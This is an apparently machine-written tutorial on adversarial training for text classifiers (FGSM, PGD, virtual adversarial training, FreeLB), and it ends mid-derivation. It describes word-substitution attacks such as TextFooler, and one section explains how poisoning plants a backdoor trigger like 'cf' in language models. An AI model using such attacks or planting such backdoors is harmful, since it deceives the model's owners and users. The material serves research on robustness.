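# Adversarial training and continuous relaxations for robust language processing

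## Text models, adversarial examples and the two kinds of attacker

In adversarial training, engineers train a machine-learning model on inputs deliberately altered to raise its error, so that it makes fewer mistakes when somebody else alters its inputs. The method comes from image recognition, where changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make a good classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Language models have a similar weakness, since replacing one word with a near-synonym can reverse a classifier's rating of a film review. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and much of the research on adversarial training for language concerns ways around that obstacle. Attackers can also tamper with a language model's training data before the model is finished.

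### From text to a prediction

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be turned into numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token then becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. One-hot vectors carry no information about meaning, because any two different ones are the same distance apart. For example, "good" is as far from "excellent" as from "carburettor".

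The embedding matrix supplies what the one-hot vectors lack. It holds one column of real numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by a one-hot vector picks out the matching column, which is the token's embedding. In the notation of Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, the one-hot vectors of a sentence form a matrix $Z = [z_1, \dots, z_n]$, the embedding matrix is $V$, and the embedded sentence is

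$$X = VZ.$$

Take a toy vocabulary of "film", "good" and "bad", with two numbers per embedding:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 & 0.8 \\ 0.7 & 0.2 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V z_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and training sets their values along with the rest of the model.

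The remaining layers turn $X$ into a prediction, for instance a probability of 0.8 that a review is positive. A loss function $L$ then scores the prediction against the right label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$ and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation yields the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how the loss would change if the input numbers changed a little. Many attacks, and most adversarial training, use this input gradient.

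### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes such errors to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a linear model scores an image by a weighted sum of its $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Shifting every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. The change in score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. The paper argues that neural networks share this weakness because engineers design them to behave almost linearly over short distances, which makes them easier to train.

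The same reasoning gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

*Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standard illustration, in which such a step changes a classifier's output from "panda" to "gibbon". On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a scale where ink runs from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a network's error rate to 89.4%. They then trained the same kind of network on both clean and altered digits, recomputing the alterations as the parameters changed, and the error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Networks trained instead with two kinds of random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits. A random direction has,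 on average, almost no component along the gradient, so random noise rarely produces a difficult example.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

For each example, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, with size at most the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ defines the perturbation's size. Bounding the max norm limits the change to any single number, while bounding the $\ell_2$ norm limits the overall length of the change, so a value of $\epsilon$ can be interpreted only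 if the norm is known.

For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. The fast gradient sign method approximates it with a single step; projected gradient descent takes several smaller ones, each from the point that the last one reached:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point that leaves the permitted region around the original input back to the nearest point inside it. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, its steps increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would not find much more damaging perturbations, though it cannot rule out rare ones. When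 they trained networks against the weaker one-step attack at large radii, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and showed no robustness to projected gradient descent.

### Why words resist small changes

A one-hot vector can't be changed slightly and still represent a word. If its 1 becomes 0.99, the result represents no word, and the closest valid input is a different token. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, gave this as their reason for perturbing embeddings instead. However, words with nearby embeddings can differ in meaning. In their baseline classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", which is reasonable for a model that had learned from word patterns, since both adjectives fit in front of the same nouns. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural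 Language Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that text also differs from images because readers can see every altered word, whereas viewers overlook faint changes to thousands of pixels.

A small enough change to an image doesn't alter what it shows, but replacing one word in a text can change the correct label. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), a paper on synonym attacks, describes an attack on a sentiment classifier that replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. The altered review is not an adversarial example, because the classifier would be right to change its prediction.

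A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the model makes a mistake. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of such attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence.

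*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that found this swap. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much the prediction depends on it, then starts with the most influential word. It collects up to 50 candidate replacements with similar word vectors and discards any that are a different part of speech or that, by an automatic measure, change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the prediction, it keeps the one of those closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it takes the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the right label and moves on to the next word. On IMDB film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

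Researchers disagree about how many of these altered texts keep their correct label. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge 100 reviews altered by their own attack, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, later examined 26,600 replacements made by an attack that draws on WordNet, a lexical database. They found that only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word as it was used in the sentence. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" makes no sense. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to several language tasks and found that at least four out of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the resulting texts.

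The 92.3% is a share of individual answers about one attack on one task, while the 10% is the share of texts that passed a stricter vote, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Still, a good part of the damage reported for word-substitution attacks probably comes from texts whose correct label had changed or become unclear. But models still do poorly on the texts that remain after filtering. ELECTRA-Large, another pretrained model, scored an average of 41.69 on the texts that Wang and colleagues kept, against 93.16 on the ordinary versions of the tasks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes natural-sounding altered texts that also misled two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

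### The input attacker and the training-time attacker

All of these attacks target a model that has already been trained. The input attacker cannot change the model's parameters and controls only the input text. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes white-box attackers, who can read the parameters and compute gradients, from black-box attackers, who cannot. TextFooler needs only black-box access because it uses just the model's predictions and confidence scores for the texts it submits. An attacker may misspell words, swap them or insert whole sentences. The attack succeeds if the correct answer stays the same but the model gives a wrong one or, in a targeted attack, a particular wrong one.

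The training-time attacker acts before training ends. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, divide these attacks by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with training examples, and the victim trains on them with an ordinary procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model.

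An attacker who poisons training data usually aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, the attacker might insert the meaningless string "cf" into a small share of the training reviews and label all of those reviews positive. A model trained on them learns to treat "cf" as a sign of praise, so anyone who knows the trigger can get a positive verdict on any text by adding it. The attack succeeds if the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour and the model performs normally on everything else, so that its owner notices nothing. Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. The attacker might change the labels of every training example about a chosen subject, for instance, so that the model later makes mistakes on unaltered texts about it.

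An input attacker has to find an unintended mistake that remains after training, while a training-time attacker chooses the mistake in advance. Training on small perturbations generally does not remove the mistake a training-time attacker has chosen.

### What a robustness figure measures

This research commonly uses three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a stated attack achieves its aim. When an input attack starts only from examples that the model classifies correctly, its success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, that is (90.9 − 13.6) / 90.9, or about 85%. For a backdoor, the success rate is the share of triggered inputs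 that produce the planted behaviour, and high clean accuracy helps the attacker.

A model can be robust only to a specified set of changes. Morris and colleagues trained two versions of a small recurrent network on 3,000 film-review sentences, one normally and one adversarially on TextFooler's examples, then ran five attacks against each.

| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after training on TextFooler examples |
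|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 77.30% | 61.85% |
| TextFooler (near-synonyms) | 2.23% | 29.63% |
| DeepWordBug (character edits) | 23.46% | 40.09% |
| BAE (words proposed by BERT) | 25.51% | 39.36% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 59.01% | 52.60% |
| HotFlip (gradient-guided word swaps) | 64.57% | 55.75% |

The ordinary network has almost no robustness to TextFooler but is fairly robust to HotFlip. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy against three of the attacks and lowered it against the other two. Yet the success rate of all five attacks fell, HotFlip's from about 16% to 10%, because the retrained network classified fewer examples correctly before any attack. Whether training on TextFooler's examples made the network more robust to HotFlip therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure is very useful without the clean accuracy.

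The size of the permitted changes matters as much as their kind. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, trained at a radius of 0.3, held up well to that point, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after it. The effort put into the search matters just as much. Their classifier for small colour photographs scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent at the same radius. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports the same problem in models that rank or score texts. Its word and character attacks could test 256 candidate texts per step for up to 512 steps, and smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were. Substitutions that change the correct label have the opposite effect, making a model look worse than it is.

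## Perturbing word embeddings with one gradient step

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues became, as far as they knew, the first to improve a text model with adversarial training. Their classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal summary after each one. They trained the network first to predict the next word in a large body of text and then to classify, and they perturbed the embeddings during the second stage.

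### The perturbation and its loss

Suppose a text has $T$ words and each embedding has $D$ entries. Laying the embeddings end to end gives one long vector $s$ with $TD$ entries. A pass through the network gives the probability of the right label $y$, and backpropagation gives the gradient of its logarithm with respect to $s$:

$$g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta).$$

Moving $s$ along $g$ makes the right label more probable, so over a short distance the most damaging direction is the opposite one. The perturbation is a single step that way, of length $\epsilon$:

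$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

A second pass computes the loss at $s + r$. The average over all $N$ labelled texts is the adversarial loss,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_n; \theta),$$

and training minimises the sum of this and the ordinary loss. The hat on $\theta$ marks the parameters' current values, which the calculation of $r$ treats as constants. Each update therefore lowers the loss at the point the perturbation has reached, and ignores the fact that new parameters would also produce a new perturbation.

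Here $\epsilon$ bounds the $\ell_2$ length of the whole perturbation, so each number in the embeddings changes in proportion to its own gradient, unlike in the fast gradient sign method. The bound applies to all the words in a text together, and the embeddings of the words that most affect the prediction move furthest.

A small example shows the effect. A classifier takes a single word with the embedding $s = (1, 1)$ and has the weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its logit, the score before conversion to a probability, is $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts this to a probability of 0.80 that the text is positive. If the text is positive, the loss is 0.22.

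The gradient is $g = (1 - 0.80)\,w \approx (0.12, 0.16)$, which points in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the perturbation is $(-0.3, -0.4)$ and the embedding moves to $(0.7, 0.6)$. The logit drops to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71, while the loss rises to 0.34.

No other perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the logit more here, because the logit of a linear classifier can fall by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the equivalent result for the max norm and noted how it differs from an ordinary penalty on large weights. Adversarial training subtracts a fixed amount from the logit, which hardly changes the loss once the classifier is confident enough, while an ordinary weight penalty remains however confident the classifier becomes.

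A perturbation at right angles to the gradient, $(0.4, -0.3)$, also has length 0.5, but it moves the embedding to $(1.4, 0.7)$, where the logit is $0.84 + 0.56 = 1.4$, the same as before. The classifier therefore learns nothing more from this altered example than from the original.

A random perturbation of a whole text is almost always nearly at a right angle to the gradient, though this seldom happens in two dimensions. The average IMDB review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, which makes 61,184 dimensions. In that space, a random direction typically has about 1/250 of its length along the gradient, and half the time that part points the wrong way and lowers the loss. This is why random noise regularises a model (stops it from overfitting its training data) less than a gradient step does.

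### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Training could make these perturbations ineffective by enlarging the embeddings. If we multiply the embedding in the example by ten and divide the weights by ten, we get $s = (10, 10)$ and $w = (0.06, 0.08)$. The logit is still 1.4, and the classifier treats every real word exactly as it did before, but the worst perturbation of length 0.5 now lowers the logit by only 0.05 and raises the loss from 0.22 to just 0.23. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks. Training made the hidden activations very large if nothing bounded them.

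Miyato and colleagues therefore replaced each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised version,

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},$$

in which the mean and variance run over the vocabulary and weight each word by its frequency in the training texts. Over running text every entry then has mean 0 and variance 1, however large the underlying embeddings grow. It also becomes possible to say how big a perturbation is. The vector $s$ for an average IMDB review has a length of roughly 250, so the radius of 5 that worked well on that collection is about 2% of it. Normalisation alone did not improve the classifier, whose error rate without adversarial training was 7.39% with normalised embeddings and 7.33% with ordinary ones.

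This fixes the scale of the vocabulary as a whole, but some words can still have longer embeddings than others. *DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a pretrained language model of the same name, reports that this variation grows with model size and makes adversarial training unstable. Its remedy is to normalise each embedding vector before perturbing it. The DeBERTa team used the technique only on its largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and left a fuller study for later.

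### Virtual adversarial training

The adversarial loss contains the right label $y$, and somebody has to supply that label. Virtual adversarial training removes the need for it by comparing the model's output on a perturbed input with its own output on the clean one. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed the method on images and toy data. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

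$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The perturbation is the one that changes the output distribution most:

$$r_{\text{v-adv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid s + r; \hat\theta)\big].$$

Training then adds the divergence at this point to the ordinary loss. The method is called "virtual" because it uses the model's current prediction on the clean text in place of the label.

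Finding this perturbation is harder than finding the earlier one. Write $D(r)$ for the divergence that a perturbation $r$ causes. With no perturbation the two distributions are identical, so $D(0) = 0$. That is the lowest value $D$ can take, which means its gradient at $r = 0$ is zero and gives no direction to follow. The first useful term in the Taylor expansion is the quadratic one,

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r,$$

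where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $D$ at $r = 0$. Among all perturbations of length $\epsilon$, the one that makes this expression largest lies along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. But for an average IMDB review $H$ has more than 3.7 billion entries, and the time needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector without a full eigendecomposition. It starts from a random unit vector $d$ and repeatedly replaces it with $Hd$, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication scales the component of $d$ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so $d$ gradually turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This works as long as the starting vector is not exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector.

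Nobody needs to write out $H$ either. Because the gradient of $D$ is zero at the origin, its value a tiny distance $\xi$ away gives the product directly:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d) - \nabla_r D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(\xi d)}{\xi}.$$

One backpropagation computes the right-hand side, and the rescaling makes the division by $\xi$ irrelevant. With a single iteration the whole method reduces to

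$$r_{\text{v-adv}} \approx \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r D(r)\Big|_{r = \xi d}.$$

This looks much like the version that uses labels. The gradient is zero at the unperturbed embedding, so the method first adds a small random vector, then uses the gradient at the new point as the direction of the perturbation.

In the two-number example, the Hessian is $p(1-p)\,w w^{\top}$, so only movement along $w$ changes the output. Starting from $d = (1, 0)$, the product $Hd$ points along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and one iteration gives the perturbation $(0.3, 0.4)$, which raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.87, a divergence of 0.018. Starting from $d = (-1, 0)$ gives $(-0.3, -0.4)$, which lowers the probability to 0.71, a divergence of 0.022. The quadratic approximation gives 0.020 for both because it has the same value for $r$ and $-r$. A virtual adversarial perturbation may therefore make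 the model more confident in the right answer, and training discourages that change as well.

Real networks have more than one sensitive direction, so a single iteration might not be enough. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, tested this on small colour photographs and got error rates of 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They inferred that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the next, and warned that other data or models might behave differently. They said the method needs at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

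The divergence doesn't use the label, so the average can include unlabelled texts as well as labelled ones. The same team demonstrated the benefit on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the classifier's boundary cut through clusters of points, and small perturbations near the boundary changed the output greatly. Penalising those changes pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so each cluster took the label of its few labelled members. The method assumes that nearby inputs usually share a label. It also needs the ordinary loss, because a classifier that gave every text the same output would have a virtual adversarial loss of zero.

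### The 2016 experiments

Miyato and colleagues tried both methods on IMDB, which has 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and 50,000 without labels. Their baseline used dropout, which sets randomly chosen embedding entries to zero during training. As a control, they replaced the adversarial perturbations with random ones.

| Training method | Test error on IMDB |
|---|---|
| Dropout alone | 7.39% |
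| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Adversarial training | 6.21% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial losses together | 6.09% |

The best earlier result was 5.94%, from a more complicated model. With adversarial training on the labelled reviews alone, the model eventually overfitted, and even its resistance to perturbations on test reviews got worse. Virtual adversarial training, which used three times as many reviews, did not have this problem.

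Every adversarial method beat every random one, but noise still helped. On all 75,000 reviews, it achieved about two-fifths of the improvement that virtual adversarial training did. That is more than the argument from right angles would suggest, but that argument concerns only the gradient, and noise also acts through the curvature of the output. Miyato and colleagues explained in their 2017 work on images that noise penalises the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, while virtual adversarial training penalises the largest one. They also tested whether noise did worse merely because it made the updates more erratic. Noise still did worse on handwritten digits when they averaged nine random perturbations per update to correct for this.

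On Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%, and combining the two lowered it to 16.6%. The dataset had only 9,596 labelled snippets, averaging 20 words, against 7.9 million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the loss on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on labelled text, making the model's predictions more stable but less accurate.

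Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. Among the neighbours of "good", "bad" fell from third in the baseline to 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training, but only to sixth after training with random noise. Among the neighbours of "bad", "good" fell from fourth to 36th. Their closeness in the baseline is a problem for a sentiment classifier because a small step from one word towards the other can reverse its prediction, and training on such steps moves the words apart.

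Few researchers would now choose this method to learn from unlabelled text. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Balanced Deep Representation Distributions* (2026) describes the field as relying mainly on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled texts. Other methods compare predictions on lightly and heavily reworded versions of a text, made, for instance, by translating it into another language and back.

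### Random noise in pretrained models

Later work on large pretrained models made the case against random noise less clear. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) used an objective much like that of virtual adversarial training, but added random noise to the embeddings instead of searching for an adversarial direction. They then penalised the resulting change in output. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model related to BERT, this method matched or beat two adversarial methods on most of the language tasks tested. It needed the equivalent of four forward passes per update, compared with at least six for the adversarial methods and three for ordinary fine-tuning.

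Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, went further and just added noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. LLaMA-2-7B's score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of answer quality, rose from 29.79% to 64.69%. Neither result contradicts the geometry, because both concern performance on ordinary inputs. Pretraining has given these models useful representations, and gentle smoothing in all directions may be enough to preserve them.

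Gradient-chosen perturbations again have an advantage when data is scarce. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) combined one-step perturbations with parameter-efficient fine-tuning techniques such as LoRA, which leave most of a pretrained model fixed and train a small number of parameters. On IMDB, adversarial training raised the accuracy of BERT with LoRA only from 88.30% to 88.89%. On a set of customers' banking questions, with 5% of the training data, it raised accuracy from 36.29% to 43.30%. Their perturbations also beat NEFTune noise on questions with deleted, swapped or replaced words.

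These gains depended heavily on the setting. With another pretrained model and a small set of banking questions, the average improvement was 19.6 percentage points for LoRA but 0.9 for fine-tuning all the parameters. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a fully trainable model overfits the perturbed examples. They also found the method less effective for text-generation tasks. Accuracy also depended on the radius. On about a tenth of the banking data, it was 72.86% with a max-norm radius of 0.0001, 63.03% with 0.001, and 4.41% with 0.01. The two larger radii gave worse results than no adversarial training.

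### A regulariser and not a defence

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method exclusively as a regulariser, writing that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, so an attacker who can only type text cannot feed one to the model.

The sizes involved support their caution. A normalised embedding with 256 entries has a typical length of 16. If "good" and "bad" both had that length, swapping one for the other in the baseline model would move the embedding by about 14, nearly three times the radius for an entire review. Training at that radius therefore never reaches even one such swap, and whether its benefits extend that far has to be tested by experiment.

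*Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), an entry in a competition to detect hate speech in Bengali, used one-step embedding perturbations in the hope of making its classifier robust to typing errors and disguised spellings in YouTube comments. The team preferred one step to projected gradient descent because it halved the training time.

### Steering perturbations towards real words

If a perturbed embedding matches no word, nobody can read it and see what the model found difficult. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, tried to make perturbations readable by allowing them to point only along the lines that join a word to other words. For a word with embedding $w^{(t)}$ and another vocabulary word with embedding $w_k$, the direction between them is the unit vector

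$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|_2}.$$

The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, $r^{(t)} = \sum_k \alpha_k^{(t)} d_k^{(t)}$, so the search is now over the weights $\alpha$. As before, one gradient step gives an approximate solution, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, rescaled to length $\epsilon$. A large positive weight means that moving towards that word raises the loss sharply, while a negative weight moves the embedding away from the word.

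The restriction usually weakens the perturbation. Suppose the word at $(1, 1)$ in the earlier example had just one neighbour, at $(1, 0)$. The only permitted line runs straight down, so a perturbation of length 0.5 is $(0, -0.5)$. It raises the loss to 0.31, while the unrestricted step raises it to 0.34.

The method is also slower. Computing the directions between all pairs of words takes time proportional to the square of the vocabulary size, so Sato and colleagues used only each word's ten nearest neighbours, which they found again at every training iteration. They expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but the error rate fell on most datasets.

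| Collection | No adversarial training | Unrestricted perturbation | Perturbation along lines to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

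The two adversarial methods differ by only 10 reviews out of 25,000 on IMDB and 17 snippets out of 1,066 on Rotten Tomatoes. It is safer to conclude that the restriction did no general harm than that it helped.

Restricting the perturbations clearly made them more readable. To turn a perturbation into text, Sato and colleagues replaced the original word with the word whose direction had the largest weight. In one negative review, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped the classifier's prediction to positive, which is a genuine adversarial example. When they looked for the nearest word to an unrestricted perturbation, they got nonsense, such as a misspelt "unfortunately" in place of "practise".

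But a readable perturbation can change the correct label. In another review, the method pointed from "better" to "worse", a swap that should change the classifier's prediction. The perturbed embeddings used in training also don't correspond to real words, because each one combines up to ten directions and the radius sets how far it moves. Combining directions seems to matter. When Sato and colleagues used only the most damaging direction for each word, the error rate on IMDB was 6.64%, hardly better than the 6.69% from picking one of the ten neighbours at random.

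Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, added a limit on the number of words perturbed. Their method projects perturbations onto directions towards nearby words and then drops any below a certain size, so only a few words in each text change. This is closer to what a person could do by editing a sentence, but the method still searches among vectors, and changing the words may still change the correct answer.

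## Several gradient steps on pretrained transformers

Miyato and colleagues perturbed a small recurrent network, but by 2019 most language researchers had moved to transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, which read all the tokens of a text together and represent each one according to its context. Engineers pretrain such a model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples of one task. Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB for fine-tuning. It uses several gradient steps to find each perturbation, and they intended it to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security.

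### What a single step misses

A single step was enough for the linear classifier in the earlier example because the steepest direction is the same everywhere. In a deep network, that direction changes from point to point.

Suppose a perturbation $(a, b)$ raises the loss by $a + 4ab$, and the perturbation radius is 1. The gradient is $(1 + 4b,\; 4a)$, which is $(1, 0)$ at the starting point $(0, 0)$. One step of length 1 ends at $(1, 0)$ and raises the loss by 1. If the steps are half as long, the first ends at $(0.5, 0)$, where the gradient is $(1, 2)$, and the second ends near $(0.72, 0.45)$, where the loss has risen by 2.0. A third step goes outside the radius and is projected back to $(0.80, 0.60)$, where the rise is 2.72, compared with a maximum of 2.74 within the radius.

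Each step of projected gradient descent takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and the parameter update then takes another pair. An update with $K$ steps therefore takes about $K + 1$ times as much computation as in ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training an image classifier took 780 minutes normally and 5,418 minutes with seven steps.

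Going back to one gradient step is risky at large radii. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned to resist one-step attacks but not stronger ones, a failure that image researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training for images, includes one-step training only as a baseline for judging how well other methods avoid this failure.

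### Reusing the gradients

Backpropagation works from the output back to the input, so a pass that computes the input gradient can also give the gradient for every parameter with almost no extra computation. Projected gradient descent discards these parameter gradients on every pass except the last.

The "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues processes the same small batch of examples $m$ times in a row. After each pass, it uses the gradients from that pass both to move the parameters to lower the loss and to move the perturbation to raise it. It goes through the training set $m$ times less often to keep the total number of passes constant. With $m = 8$, the image classifier took 785 minutes to train and kept 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack, against 45.8% for the classifier that had needed 5,418 minutes.

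The drawback is that both updates are always slightly out of date. The new perturbation comes from a gradient of the old network, but the next pass applies it to a network whose parameters have just changed. The parameter update likewise comes from a gradient computed with the old perturbation, but the next pass uses the new one. Zhu and colleagues call this the stale gradient problem and expect it to be worse when the steps are large.

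*You Only Propagate Once*, or YOPO (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), saved time in another way. A perturbation affects the later layers only through the first layer's output. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore the gradient of the loss with respect to that output multiplied by the derivative of the first layer. The loss gradient takes a full pass to compute, while the derivative takes little compute. YOPO computes the loss gradient once, treats it as constant and updates the perturbation $n$ times through the first layer alone. It repeats this $m$ times, adds up the parameter gradients and updates the parameters once. Ten perturbation updates can then take five full passes. On small images, YOPO matched the accuracy of projected gradient descent in a fifth to a quarter of the time.

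Zhu and colleagues pointed out that if the first layer is linear, as in the original experiments, its derivative is the same everywhere, so the $n$ low-compute updates all go in the same direction and amount to only one longer step.

### FreeLB line by line

FreeLB keeps the parameter gradients from every pass but waits until the end to use them. For each batch it begins with a random perturbation,

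$$\delta_0 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\, U(-\epsilon, \epsilon),$$

where $U$ draws each entry uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and $N$ is the number of entries. The division keeps the length of the whole perturbation at or below $\epsilon$, and typically near $0.58\,\epsilon$. FreeLB also sets a running total of parameter gradients, $g_0$, to zero.

Then come $K$ rounds. In round $t$, one forward and one backward pass at the perturbed embeddings $X + \delta_{t-1}$ give both gradients. FreeLB adds a share of the parameter gradient, averaged over the batch, to the running total,

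$$g_t = g_{t-1} + \frac{1}{K}\, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X + \delta_{t-1}), y\big),$$

and moves the perturbation uphill by a step of length $\alpha$, followed by the usual projection:

$$\delta_t = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_F}\right).$$

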